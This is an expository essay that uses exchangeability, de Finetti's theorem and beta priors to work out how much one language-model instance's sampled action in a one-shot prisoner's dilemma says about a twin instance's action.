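# What one model instance's sampled action says about a twin's action: exchangeability and an unknown shared distribution

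## What is being asked about two instances of one model?

A language model is a program that continues text, and many copies of one trained model can run at the same time. Each run on a prompt is an instance. People increasingly hand decisions to language models, so two instances of one model can end up playing against each other. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that this is already common, partly because users all want the few most capable models. Suppose two instances receive the same prompt, each must pick an action, and neither can see or influence the other. If one picks a certain action, how much should that change anyone's opinion about what the other will do?

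One instance's action can be evidence about its twin's, even though instances pick their words partly at random and the random draws in one run are independent of those in another. If a reasoner knew the probabilities behind the draws, one instance's draws would carry no information about the other's. But a reasoner usually doesn't know these probabilities, which the twins share, and every action is evidence about them.

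### From token probabilities to an action rate

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Software called the sampler then draws one token according to those probabilities. The new token is added to the text, and the step repeats.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one such step for the text "The dog chased", with a toy vocabulary of three words. The scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Raising e to each score and dividing each result by their total gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. "Cat" is the most likely continuation, but about one run in three produces a different word. Before this conversion, the sampler divides the scores by a setting called temperature.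 At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "cat" rises to nearly 0.9, and at 2 it falls to about 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the sampler always picks the most likely token.

Now let the prompt ask for a choice between cooperating and defecting. If the model has to answer at once with a single token, the chance that it cooperates is just the probability of that token. If it reasons first, a great many different chains of reasoning can end in the same answer, and the chance of cooperation is the sum over all of them:

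$$\theta = \sum_{\text{replies ending in "cooperate"}} P(t_1)\,P(t_2 \mid t_1)\,P(t_3 \mid t_1, t_2)\cdots$$

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of one reply, and each factor is the probability that the sampler draws that token, given the prompt and the text so far. Nobody can compute this sum for a real model that reasons at length. Still, the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the prompt and the sampler settings together determine its value, which is the action rate, θ.

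One can estimate θ by running the model repeatedly. Foster (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Mix?* with six models and simple two-player games, starting a new conversation for every decision and holding the model and sampler settings constant. Foster collected 40 replies to each version of a prompt from the models run on local hardware and 10 from the commercial ones.

The value of θ belongs to one exact prompt, never to a model in general, because even the order in which a prompt lists the actions can change it. In one version of the game, the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either action, and Gemma 4, after reasoning, chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Half of Foster's prompts listed one action first and half listed the other, so the pooled share was one half. That share combines prompts with θ at or near 1 and prompts with θ at or near 0, even though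 it matches what a fair coin would give.

### The running case

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. In the case that matters here, two instances of one model play it once, on the same prompt, for these points:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Instance cooperates** | 2 each | instance 0, twin 3 |
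| **Instance defects** | instance 3, twin 0 | 1 each |

The "twin" is another instance of the same model, given the same prompt but sampled separately. The two instances exchange no messages, and there are no later rounds in which to punish or reward. If the twin cooperates with probability q, an instance gets 2q points on average by cooperating and 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q by defecting. Defecting therefore earns one point more on average, whatever q is. But if both defect, each gets one point instead of the two each would get if both cooperated.

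Philosophers have long discussed a purer version of this question, in which an agent faces a dilemma against a perfect psychological twin. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe in *Functional Decision Theory*, both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. Two instances running at temperature zero come close to this if the hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly. At ordinary temperatures they are less alike, since identical weights and prompts can still lead to different actions. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a predictor who builds a model of an agent, and remark that randomness in the agent weakens the link between the two without eliminating it. But for sampled twins, whether any evidential link survives depends on what the reasoner already knows.

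### Two coins

If a reasoner knows that a coin has a 70% chance of heads and sees it land heads, their credence in heads on the next toss (the probability they assign to it) should stay at 70%. It should also stay at 70% after a tail, or even ten tails, as long as the reasoner really does know the chance.

In a second case, a drawer holds equal numbers of two kinds of unlabelled coin. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 50%. Someone pulls out a coin at random. Before any toss, the credence in heads is the average of 90% and 50%, which is again 70%. This coin and the 70% coin are therefore equally good for a bet on a single toss, but not for a bet on the second toss once the first result is known.

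Working out the difference requires prior, conditional and posterior probabilities. A prior probability is a credence held before seeing the evidence; here the prior that the coin is of the 90% kind is one half. A conditional probability is the probability of one claim supposing another is true. It equals the probability that both claims hold divided by the probability of the supposition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains. The chance that the coin is of the 90% kind and also lands heads is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the chance of heads overall is 0.70. So the probability that it is a 90% coin, given a head, is 0.45 / 0.70, or about 64%. Once the coin lands heads, this figure becomes the posterior probability, the credence held after seeing the evidence.

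Averaging again, with 64% on the 90% kind and 36% on the 50% kind, gives a credence of about 76% in a second head, up from 70% before the first toss. If the toss had come up tails, the posterior for the 90% kind would have been 0.05 / 0.30, or about 17%, and the credence in heads next time would have been about 57%.

*Updating and Prediction*, a chapter from a probability textbook, states the general point that tosses are independent given the coin's chance of heads, but not when that chance is unknown. In both cases, one toss has no effect on the next. The first toss changes only what it is reasonable to believe about the unlabelled coin. A bystander who saw the label before it fell off would find no evidence in the first toss about the second, but someone who watched the same tosses without having seen the label would. *Updating and Prediction* goes on to treat chances that can lie anywhere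 between 0 and 1, and Bruno de Finetti's theorem takes the idea further.

An instance deciding whether to cooperate is in the position of someone holding the unlabelled coin. Its θ has a definite value, as the coin has a definite bias, but that doesn't mean the instance knows it. The evidence that models have inside access to their own tendencies is poor. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how twelve model configurations behaved on nine evaluations, for example how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user pushes back, and asked each model to predict its own rates. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But asking the same question about "capable AI agents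 in general" gave 0.28, so what the models knew seems to have been about AI assistants in general. The nine evaluations did not include a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Self-knowledge could be better there, though it is hard to see why.

An instance also cannot learn θ from its own stated intentions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Lee and Kim (2026) gave models a target distribution. When the models described it in a single reply, about 3% of the probability was misplaced. When they produced one sample per call over 200 calls, about half of the probability was misplaced. A reply such as "I would cooperate with probability 0.3" is therefore weak evidence that θ is 0.3.

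An instance can know a good deal about θ without knowing its exact value. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them to maximize their own points. When the prompt didn't mention any similarity between the players, every model defected essentially every time, except the older GPT-4o, which mixed the two actions thoroughly. (The models answered with a strategy, which could be a set of probabilities, so these are not quite action rates.) An instance that knew of such results would have reason to expect a low θ on that sort of prompt.

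### Agreement, evidence and choice

"Will my twin do what I do?" runs together a question about frequency, a question about evidence and a question about what to choose.

The frequency is the agreement rate, the probability that two instances take the same action. Two tosses of the 70% coin agree with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Two tosses of the unlabelled coin agree with probability 0.82 if it is the 90% kind and 0.50 if it is the other kind, which averages to 0.66.

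The credence difference, Δ, measures how much evidence this instance's action gives about the twin's. It is the credence that the twin cooperates given that this instance cooperates, minus the credence that the twin cooperates given that this instance defects. If heads stands for cooperation, Δ is zero for the 70% coin. For the unlabelled coin it is 76% minus 57%, or 19 percentage points.

The agreement rate can't stand in for Δ, even though the coin with the higher agreement rate also has the higher Δ in that example. Suppose an engineer knows from an enormous log of runs that θ is 1%. Twins then agree about 98% of the time, almost always because both defect, but Δ is zero. In the rare run where an instance cooperates, the chance that its twin cooperates is still 1%. An instance that cooperates because it reads the 98% as "whatever I do, my twin will almost certainly do too" will almost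 certainly face a defector and do worse than if it had defected.

Language models also vary in which of these readings they adopt. In an early version of their prompt, Kundu and colleagues told each model that it was X% similar to its opponent. Some models took this as a vague likeness, some as an X% chance that the two answers were correlated, and some as an X% chance that both players sampled from the same distribution. The team reworded the prompt because these readings imply different decision rules. Even then, some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would copy their action, most often assuming that it would otherwise defect. Under that assumption, at 80% similarity, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points and defecting is worth 1. This calculation is correct if the 80% holds for each action separately. An overall agreement rate of 80% doesn't guarantee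 that, as the engineer's 98% shows. Nor does a shared distribution, since two instances of one model on one prompt are certain to share one, and Δ can still be zero.

Two theories of rational choice disagree about what an instance should choose. Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that one should choose the action whose performance would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should choose the action with the best expected causal effects. Since neither instance can affect the other, CDT recommends defecting for the extra point, however large Δ is. Under EDT, the choice depends on the size of Δ. Cooperating is better news about the twin than defecting whenever Δ is above zero, and the news may be good enough to outweigh the lost point.

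Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, take the evidential side. They argue that an agent uncertain about itself should treat its own action as evidence about similar agents, such as AIs built on the same base model. A defender of CDT can accept this evidence, including the exact value of Δ, and still defect.

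## Why are independently sampled actions evidence about each other?

The unlabelled coin had only two possible biases, both equally likely. An instance deciding whether to cooperate has no such short list of possible action rates, and it may never have considered θ. In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that covers this case. If a reasoner thinks the order of the actions carries no information, its credences about them are exactly those someone would have about flips of a coin taken from a drawer of coins with different biases, even if the reasoner has never thought of them that way.

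### Exchangeable actions

Suppose someone runs a model three times on one prompt and records C for each cooperation and D for each defection. If the runs differ only in their order, a reasoner who hasn't seen the results should consider CCD, CDC and DCC equally likely. Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, defines a series as exchangeable if its joint probabilities stay the same under every reordering. With two possible actions, the probability of a record then depends only on how many Cs and Ds it contains.

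Tosses of a coin with a known bias are exchangeable, and so are tosses of the unlabelled coin, but only the tosses of the known coin are independent. For the unlabelled coin, a head followed by a tail has probability 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.17, and a tail followed by a head has the same probability. Two heads have probability 0.53. With the 70% coin, the probability is 0.21 for a head and a tail in either order and 0.49 for two heads.

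Exchangeability is a property of a reasoner's credences. It is easy to justify for repeated runs of one model on one prompt, because every run starts fresh from the same weights, prompt and sampler settings. The justification weakens if the prompts differ or the runs share a random seed (the number software uses to generate its random draws).

### De Finetti's theorem

Take a series of actions that could go on forever, and suppose that a reasoner's credences about it are exchangeable. Then there is exactly one probability distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every record of n actions containing k cooperations,

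$$P(\text{record}) = \int_0^1 \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}\, d\mu(\theta)$$

The expression θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability of the record if the runs are independent and each ends in cooperation with probability θ. The integral averages that probability over the possible values of θ, weighted by μ. For the unlabelled coin, μ puts half its weight on 0.9 and half on 0.5, so the probability of two heads is the average of 0.81 and 0.25, which is again 0.53. Mathematicians call this average a mixture of independent series.

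Every mixture is exchangeable, since the order of the actions doesn't appear in the formula. De Finetti proved the converse. If a reasoner's credences about the actions are exchangeable, they already contain exactly one prior over θ, even if the reasoner started with no notion of an action rate. *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009) describes a Bayesian's prior over an unknown distribution as logically equivalent to the assumption that the data are exchangeable. An instance with exchangeable credences about its model's runs therefore has an opinion about the action rate, though it may never have worked out what that opinion is.

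The theorem also holds for more than two possible actions. According to *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009), de Finetti proved the two-outcome version in 1931 and extended it to numerical outcomes in 1937. In *Symmetric measures on Cartesian products* (1955), Hewitt and Savage extended it to outcomes in any compact Hausdorff space, which covers any finite list of outcomes. They pictured exchangeable credences as the points of a convex shape. Its extreme points, like the corners of a polygon, are the independent series, and every other point is a weighted average of those.

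In the general version, the unknown is a distribution over outcomes instead of a single number. An outcome could be a choice among five moves or the full text of a reply. If replies have a maximum length, there are finitely many possible replies, so the theorem applies. One instance's chain of reasoning is then evidence about the twin's reasoning, just as its final action is evidence about the twin's action.

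### A proof by counting

Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti’s Gambit*, sketches a proof that follows one by the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman. Imagine N runs, of which K end in cooperation. Exchangeability makes every ordering of those K cooperations equally probable. Given K, then, the first two actions behave like two balls that someone draws from an urn of N balls, K of them marked C, without putting the first ball back. The probability that both are Cs is

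$$\frac{K}{N}\times\frac{K-1}{N-1}$$

Suppose 70% of the balls are Cs. With 10 balls in the urn this comes to 0.467, with 100 balls to 0.488, and with 10,000 to 0.48998. Two independent draws at θ = 0.7 would give 0.49. Taking one ball out of a huge urn barely changes what is left, so drawing without replacement comes to look like independent sampling. The same happens with longer records. Given K, the probability of one particular record of n actions with k cooperations is

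$$\binom{N-n}{K-k}\bigg/\binom{N}{K}$$

and for a fixed n this approaches θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ as N grows and the share K/N approaches θ.

The reasoner doesn't know K, so their credence in a record is an average over urns, weighted by how probable they find each value of K. The share of cooperations converges as the series gets longer, because the early actions are like a random sample from the whole series. The share among the first 1,000 actions will typically be within two percentage points of the share in the full series, however long that series is. The long-run share is θ, and the reasoner's credence distribution over it is μ. *An Information-Theoretic Proof of a Finite de Finetti Theorem* (2021) derives μ in a similar way. Its weights for a series of n outcomes are the probabilities of the series' possible averages, and these weights converge to μ as n increases.

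Kirsch's proof, which doesn't use urns, shows that the average of θᵏ under μ must equal the probability that the first k actions are all cooperations, and that these averages determine μ. The first two averages are enough to calculate how strongly two actions are correlated. The average of θ is the credence that a given instance cooperates, and the average of θ² is the credence that both do.

### Where the correlation comes from

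Let X be 1 if this instance cooperates and 0 if it defects, and define Y the same way for its twin. The covariance of X and Y is the probability that both cooperate, minus the product of their separate probabilities of cooperating. Independent actions have a covariance of zero. A positive covariance means that each is more likely to cooperate given that the other does.

For a reasoner who knows θ, each instance cooperates with probability θ and both do with probability θ², so the covariance is

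$$\theta^2 - \theta\cdot\theta = 0$$

In other words, θ screens off one action from the other: to someone who knows θ, neither action is evidence about the other.

A reasoner who doesn't know θ has to average over its possible values. Their credence that this instance cooperates is the average of θ, the prior mean m, and their credence that the twin cooperates is also m. Their credence that both cooperate is the average of θ². Writing E for an average over the reasoner's credences, Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti’s Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, take the last step:

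$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = E[\theta^2] - (E[\theta])^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\theta) = v$$

The covariance of the two actions equals the prior spread, which is the variance of the reasoner's credence distribution over θ. This variance is the average of θ² minus the square of the average θ. For the unlabelled coin, that is 0.53 − 0.49 = 0.04. Squaring the deviations gives the same result, since the two possible biases, 0.9 and 0.5, each lie 0.2 from their mean, and 0.2² = 0.04.

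The variance v is zero for the 70% coin, because its bias has only one possible value, and for the engineer who has established from a log of runs that θ is 1%. It is zero only when the reasoner is certain of θ. Someone with half their credence on 69% and half on 71% has a v of 0.0001, and so has a very slight reason to expect the twin to do what this instance did. Because a variance cannot be negative, uncertainty about a shared action rate can never turn an instance's cooperation into evidence that its twin will defect.

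The twins' actions share only part of their uncertainty. A single toss of the unlabelled coin has variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the reasoner learned which coin it was, 0.17 of that would remain on average (the mean of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5), because each toss has its own randomness. The other 0.04 comes from not knowing which coin it is, and both tosses use the same coin. Dividing 0.04 by 0.21 gives the 19 percentage points of Δ found earlier.

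None of this determines which μ a reasoner should have. Someone could have exchangeable credences with all the weight of μ on 0.7, watch a model defect a thousand times in a row, and still have 70% credence that it will cooperate next time. In *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, Hintikka (1970) objected to a treatment by the statistician Herbert Robbins that built in this kind of independence, calling it a "refusal to learn from experience". The objection doesn't apply to the engineer with the enormous log, who has already done the learning, but it does apply to an instance that simply assumes a value for θ and concludes that its own action is no evidence about its twin's. Hintikka also cautioned that it remains somewhat unclear which probability distributions represent rational learning.

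The theorem also does not establish that anyone's credences ought to be exchangeable. In a blog post about worlds that consist only of coin flips, Schwarz doubts that rational credences should be so symmetric. This doubt has less force for repeated runs of one model, because there the symmetry rests on knowledge of how the runs are produced. The mathematics leaves open the separate question of whether an action that one is still choosing belongs in the series at all.

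### Series that cannot go on

The proof depends on letting N grow without limit, but this doesn't require anyone to run a model infinitely often. The reasoner only needs exchangeable credences about series of every length, with the credences about the first few actions staying the same however many more will follow. Repeated calls to a fixed model meet this condition. Someone could always send the prompt once more, and learning that a thousand further calls will follow is no reason to change one's opinion about the first two. The company that runs the model will withdraw it some day, but that has no bearing on how likely a further call would have been to end in cooperation.

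For sampled twins, the covariance identity can also be derived more directly. The sampler makes the two runs independent given θ, which is all the identity requires, so it holds even if the model runs only twice.

Exchangeable actions can be negatively correlated if the series can't continue. Suppose a coordinating program shuffles two cards, one marked "cooperate" and one marked "defect", and deals one to each of two instances, which then take the action marked on their card. The records CD and DC each have probability ½, while CC and DD have probability zero. Swapping the instances leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the actions are exchangeable, yet anyone who sees one action knows that the other is its opposite. The covariance is 0 − ½ × ½ = −¼, and dividing by the variance of one action, also ¼, gives a correlation of −1.

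No prior over θ can reproduce this. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) credits the example to Diaconis and gives the reason. If CC has probability zero, the average of θ² is zero, so θ must be 0 with certainty. If DD has probability zero, the same argument applied to 1 − θ shows that θ must be 1 with certainty, and θ can't be both. The series can't be extended to a third instance either, because with only two possible actions, at least two of the three must act alike.

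Longer exchangeable series allow less and less of this opposition. Let N actions each have variance σ² and let every pair have correlation ρ. As Kerns and Székely show, the variance of the total number of cooperations is

$$N\sigma^2\,[\,1 + (N-1)\rho\,]$$

A variance can't be negative, so ρ is at least −1/(N − 1).

| Length of the exchangeable series | Lowest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| 2 | −1 |
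| 3 | −0.5 |
| 11 | −0.1 |
| 101 | −0.01 |

Drawing everything from an urn with a fixed number of Cs reaches the bound, because the total number of Cs drawn never varies. If the series could always be longer, ρ would have to satisfy the bound for every length, so it would have to be at least zero.

The urn also gives an exact formula that covers short and long series together. Let F be the share of cooperations among all N actions, which the reasoner may not know. Averaging the urn probability for two Cs over F gives

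$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathrm{Var}(F) - \frac{E[F(1-F)]}{N-1}$$

The variance of F raises the covariance between the two actions, since both come from the same urn. The subtracted term lowers it, since each C drawn leaves one fewer for the next draw. With the two cards, F is always ½, so its variance is zero and the covariance is −¼ ÷ 1 = −¼. With a million runs, the subtracted term is at most about a quarter of a millionth, so the covariance is practically equal to the variance of F.

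Diaconis and Freedman showed in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) that the distribution of the first k outcomes of an exchangeable series of length n is within a distance of k(k − 1)/n of some mixture of independent draws. The distance is twice the largest difference in the probability of any event. For two actions the bound is 2/n, so the probability of any event about the pair differs by at most 1/n from its value under the mixture.

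The bound is 1/n because drawing two balls with replacement differs from drawing them without replacement only if the same ball comes up twice, which has probability 1/n. The two cards show that the error can be as large as the bound. With two cards, n is 2 and the bound is ½. The cards always disagree, whereas two fair coins disagree half the time and no mixture produces disagreement more often than that. If the two actions were instead the start of an exchangeable series of 1,000, the error would be at most a tenth of a percentage point.

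The paper gives a second bound for longer records, 2ck/n, where c is the number of possible outcomes. If there are two possible actions, this bound is tighter than the first when a record contains more than five actions.

Kerns and Székely recover an exact formula for every finite exchangeable series, but they have to allow negative weights. For the two cards the weights are −½ on θ = 0, −½ on θ = 1, and 2 on θ = ½. These add up to 1 and give the right probabilities, but nobody can have a credence of −½ that a model always defects. So the formula is useful for calculation, but it can't describe someone's uncertainty about an action rate.

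### Is there really an unknown θ?

De Finetti would have disliked much of the language used here. He wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" in the preface to his *Theory of Probability*, which Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)* reprints with comments, and he compared belief in objective probability to belief in fairies and witches. On his view, a coin has no objective chance of landing heads, and people only have credences about tosses. When those credences are exchangeable, θ and μ are a convenient way of writing them down. Schwarz develops this into the view that judgements about chance express symmetries in what we believe about outcomes.

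Hintikka reports that de Finetti called the usual definition of independent events "with fixed but unknown probability" nebulous and unsatisfactory. Yet that phrase fairly describes two sampled twins. De Finetti also contrasted a biased coin with an urn of unknown composition, whose contents are an objective fact that anyone can check by looking inside. A fixed language model is much more like the urn, because its arithmetic determines its θ whether or not anyone believes in objective chances.

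Nobody can carry out that arithmetic in full, and de Finetti accepted this kind of uncertainty. In the same preface, he wrote that people can be uncertain about something a computation would settle if they are unable or unwilling to do the computation. His example was the 2,001st to 3,000th digits of π.

The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys apparently disagreed. In a passage the blog also quotes, he denied that the 10,000th digit of e has a probability of 0.1 of being a 5 just because we don't know the digit. The rules of mathematics either entail that it is a 5 or contradict it, and he held that in theory one should always work out a probability completely. By that standard, someone who had a model's weights, prompt and sampler settings ought to know θ exactly, and one run would be no evidence about another. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who annotated the preface for Bayesian Spectacles,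 sides with de Finetti. He asks why one must take all of mathematics into account for a digit of e when nobody insists on taking all of physics into account for a coin toss.

An instance deciding whether to cooperate doesn't meet Jeffreys's condition in any case, because its weights are not part of the information it has. Even with unlimited computing power, a reasoner that had only the prompt would be unsure of θ. The disagreement matters more for an engineer who has the weights on disk. Jeffreys's standard would then require a calculation that no existing computer could finish, whereas de Finetti's approach lets the engineer start from a prior and learn from runs.

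The covariance identity holds on either reading of θ. A realist assumes that θ has a definite value, that the runs are independent given θ, and that anyone who knew θ should have a credence of θ in cooperation. Averaging over θ then gives a covariance of v. A follower of de Finetti starts with exchangeable credences about the actions and calculates the covariance as the credence that both instances cooperate minus the square of the credence that one does. The two answers agree because, by de Finetti's theorem, these credences are the same ones the realist gets by averaging.

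This reasoning also works without unknown probabilities. Zabell (1989) discusses a finite version, due to the philosopher C. D. Broad, in which the fraction of successes in a finite series replaces the objective chance. Zabell sees it as an advantage that this version avoids objections to "unknown probabilities". For a language model, one can replace θ with the share of cooperations in the next million runs, which is an ordinary fact about future events. The variance of that share under a reasoner's credences differs from the covariance of two actions by at most about a quarter of a millionth.

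The choice of reading matters more for what it means to be wrong about θ. Schwarz imagines two scientists who see the same data but whose beliefs have such different symmetries that one puts the half-life of radium-227 at 42 seconds and the other at 42 years. A strict follower of de Finetti has trouble explaining what the second scientist got wrong. That difficulty doesn't arise when two people disagree about a model's θ, because θ has a definite value and they can run the model ten thousand times to see who was closer.

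## How far should one action shift the credence about a twin?

When a reasoner has only a prior over θ and one observed action, how far that action should shift their credence about the twin depends only on the prior's mean m and its spread v. Someone who can run the model ten thousand times can measure θ directly instead.

### The shift for any prior

The credence that both instances cooperate is the average of θ², which equals m² + v. Dividing it by the credence that this instance cooperates gives the credence that the twin cooperates if this instance does:

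$$P(Y=1\mid X=1)=\frac{m^2+v}{m}=m+\frac{v}{m}$$

Now suppose this instance defects. The credence that it defects and the twin cooperates is the average of θ(1 − θ), which is m − m² − v. Dividing by the credence that this instance defects, 1 − m, gives

$$P(Y=1\mid X=0)=\frac{m(1-m)-v}{1-m}=m-\frac{v}{1-m}$$

The credence difference is the gap between these two results:

$$\Delta=\frac{v}{m}+\frac{v}{1-m}=\frac{v}{m(1-m)}$$

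For the unlabelled coin, m is 0.7 and v is 0.04. A head therefore raises the credence in heads on the next toss by 0.04/0.7, or about 6 percentage points, and a tail lowers it by 0.04/0.3, or about 13 points. These shifts give the same 76% and 57% as before.

The denominator m(1 − m) is the variance of a single action, so Δ is the fraction of that variance that comes from not knowing θ. Δ reaches 1 only if the reasoner is sure that θ is either 0 or 1.

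Both conditional credences also fit a single formula. Let x be 1 if this instance cooperates and 0 if it defects. Then

$$P(Y=1\mid X=x)=(1-\Delta)\,m+\Delta\,x$$

These are the credences someone would have if the twin copied this instance's action with probability Δ and otherwise cooperated with probability m. No copying takes place, but the comparison shows what was wrong with the copying assumption used in some of Kundu and colleagues' models. Copying was a fair reading of Δ, but it was mostly combined with the assumption that a twin that didn't copy would defect.

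The prior mean alone doesn't determine Δ. For the engineer who learned from an enormous log that θ is 1%, Δ is zero. Suppose a second engineer knows only that the model does the same thing on every run, and has 1% credence that it always cooperates. Both engineers give an instance a 1% chance of cooperating, but if one does cooperate, the second engineer's credence that its twin will too rises to 100%.

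### Beta priors

A Beta(a, b) prior is convenient because its two numbers work like counts. Its density is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, and its mean is a/(a + b). Observing a cooperation multiplies the density by θ, which turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + 1, b). Observing a defection multiplies it by 1 − θ, which gives Beta(a, b + 1). Hutter (2009), in *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, describes such numbers as virtual observations, possibly fractional. The credence that the twin cooperates is the new mean, so it is

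$$\frac{a+1}{a+b+1}\ \text{ after a cooperation and }\ \frac{a}{a+b+1}\ \text{ after a defection,}$$

and the difference between them is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{a+b+1}$$

If a and b are whole numbers, drawing balls from an urn gives the same credences. The urn starts with a balls marked C and b balls marked D. We draw one and return it with an extra ball bearing the same letter. The next draw picks the extra ball with probability 1/(a + b + 1), which is Δ, and otherwise comes from the original mix.

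The priors in this table all have a mean of 0.5:

| Prior | Credence that θ is between 0.1 and 0.9 | Twin cooperates, if this instance cooperates | Twin cooperates, if this instance defects | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.05, 0.05) | 10% | 0.955 | 0.045 | 0.91 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 59% | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 80% | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.33 |
| Beta(5, 5) | 99.8% | 0.545 | 0.455 | 0.09 |
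| Beta(50, 50) | over 99.9% | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.01 |

Five reasoners with these priors would accept the same odds on a single action, but after seeing one cooperation they would disagree widely about the next action.

Beta(0.05, 0.05) suits someone who is nearly sure that the model takes the same action almost every time but has no idea which action. About 45% of its weight lies below 0.1 and another 45% above 0.9. *Approximation of improper priors* (Bioche and Druilhet, 2013) shows that as n grows, Beta(1/n, 1/n) approaches a distribution with half its weight at 0 and half at 1. In that limit, seeing one action makes the twin's action certain, and Δ is 1. A chemist reasons this way when a pinch of an unlabelled powder dissolves and she expects the rest of the jar to dissolve too. An observer would reason the same way if they knew that Gemma 4 always took the first-listed action in Foster's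 game, but not which action this prompt listed first.

The Beta(50, 50) prior, at the other end of the table, carries as much weight as a hundred earlier actions, so one more action changes the credence little. As a + b grows with the mean held at 0.5, the prior approaches certainty that the rate is one half, and Δ approaches 0.

For two actions, any other prior gives the same credences as a beta prior with the same mean and a strength of 1/Δ − 1. For the unlabelled coin the strength is 4.25, so the matching prior is Beta(2.975, 1.275), even though the coin has only two possible biases and a beta prior allows every value. The shape of the prior affects the credences only when there is a third action.

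### Rare actions say more than common ones

Suppose a reasoner's prior is Beta(9, 1), so they expect cooperation nine times in ten. If this instance cooperates, the credence that its twin will cooperate rises from 0.900 to 0.909. If it defects, the credence falls to 0.818, a change nine times as large.

Δ is 1/11 here, the same as for Beta(5, 5). Cooperation moves the credence 1/11 of the way to 1, which is 0.1 away, and defection moves it 1/11 of the way to 0, which is 0.9 away. In general, the drop after a defection is m/(1 − m) times the rise after a cooperation. The expected change is still zero, because the small rise is likely and the large drop is unlikely. If it weren't zero, the reasoner could predict which way their credence would move on average, and should have moved it already.

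In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation will often be the rare action. An instance that knew how reliably most of Kundu and colleagues' models defected might expect cooperation only 1% of the time. If it then cooperated, how much it should raise its credence that its twin cooperates would still depend on the strength of its prior. Under Beta(1, 99), the credence rises from 1% to about 2%. Under Beta(0.01, 0.99), which has the same mean, it rises to 50.5%. The first prior is about as strong as one based on a hundred runs, while the second mostly reflects a suspicion that the model never cooperates, which a single cooperation refutes.

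### More than two actions

With several possible actions, each action i has its own rate θᵢ, and the rates add up to 1. Let mᵢ be the prior mean of θᵢ. By the same division as before, if this instance takes action i, the credence that the twin takes action j is

$$m_j+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_i,\theta_j)}{m_i}$$

When i and j are the same action, the covariance is the variance of θᵢ, and the formula reduces to the one for cooperation. For two different actions, the covariance can be positive or negative. For example, a reasoner might think that a model which bids 60 in an auction on one run is also likely to bid 61 on another. A bid of 60 would then raise their credence that the twin bids 61 and lower their credence that it bids far from 60.

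The Dirichlet prior extends the beta prior to several actions by giving each one its own virtual count. Let s be the total of these counts, so that action i has a count of s·mᵢ. Hutter's formula for the credence in action i after n observations, of which nᵢ were of action i, is

$$\frac{n_i+s\,m_i}{n+s}$$

After a single observation (n = 1), the credence that the twin repeats this instance's action is (1 + s·mᵢ)/(1 + s), and the credence in each other action is multiplied by s/(1 + s). Suppose an instance can cooperate, defect or refuse to play, and each action starts with a count of 1. Whichever action the instance takes, the credence that its twin does the same rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the credence in each other action falls to 1/4.

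Taking an action instead of some other action raises the credence that the twin takes it by 1/(s + 1), which is Δ with s in place of a + b. But a Dirichlet prior treats all the other actions alike. A bid of 60 lowers the credence in a bid of 61 by the same proportion as the credence in a bid of 5, which describes most bidders poorly.

### Is any prior uninformative?

An instance that has no idea what θ is might want a prior that adds no information of its own. Bioche and Druilhet cite three candidates that the statistician James Berger listed as plausible: the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1); the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½); and the Haldane prior, written Beta(0, 0). The uniform prior gives a Δ of 1/3 and the Jeffreys prior gives a Δ of 1/2. The Haldane prior's density, 1/(θ(1 − θ)), has infinite total weight, so it isn't a probability distribution, and updating on one action doesn't make it one.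 In practice a reasoner would have to use a nearby prior such as Beta(0.05, 0.05), which gives a Δ close to 1.

Each candidate prior is flat on some scale. According to *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013), the uniform prior is flat in the probability itself, θ, the Haldane prior in the log-odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), and the Jeffreys prior in arcsin(2θ − 1). Terenin and Draper (2017), in *A Noninformative Prior on a Space of Distribution Functions*, point out that a uniform prior never stays uniform after a nonlinear change of scale, and they count this among the main reasons statisticians turned away from Bayesian methods in the 19th century.

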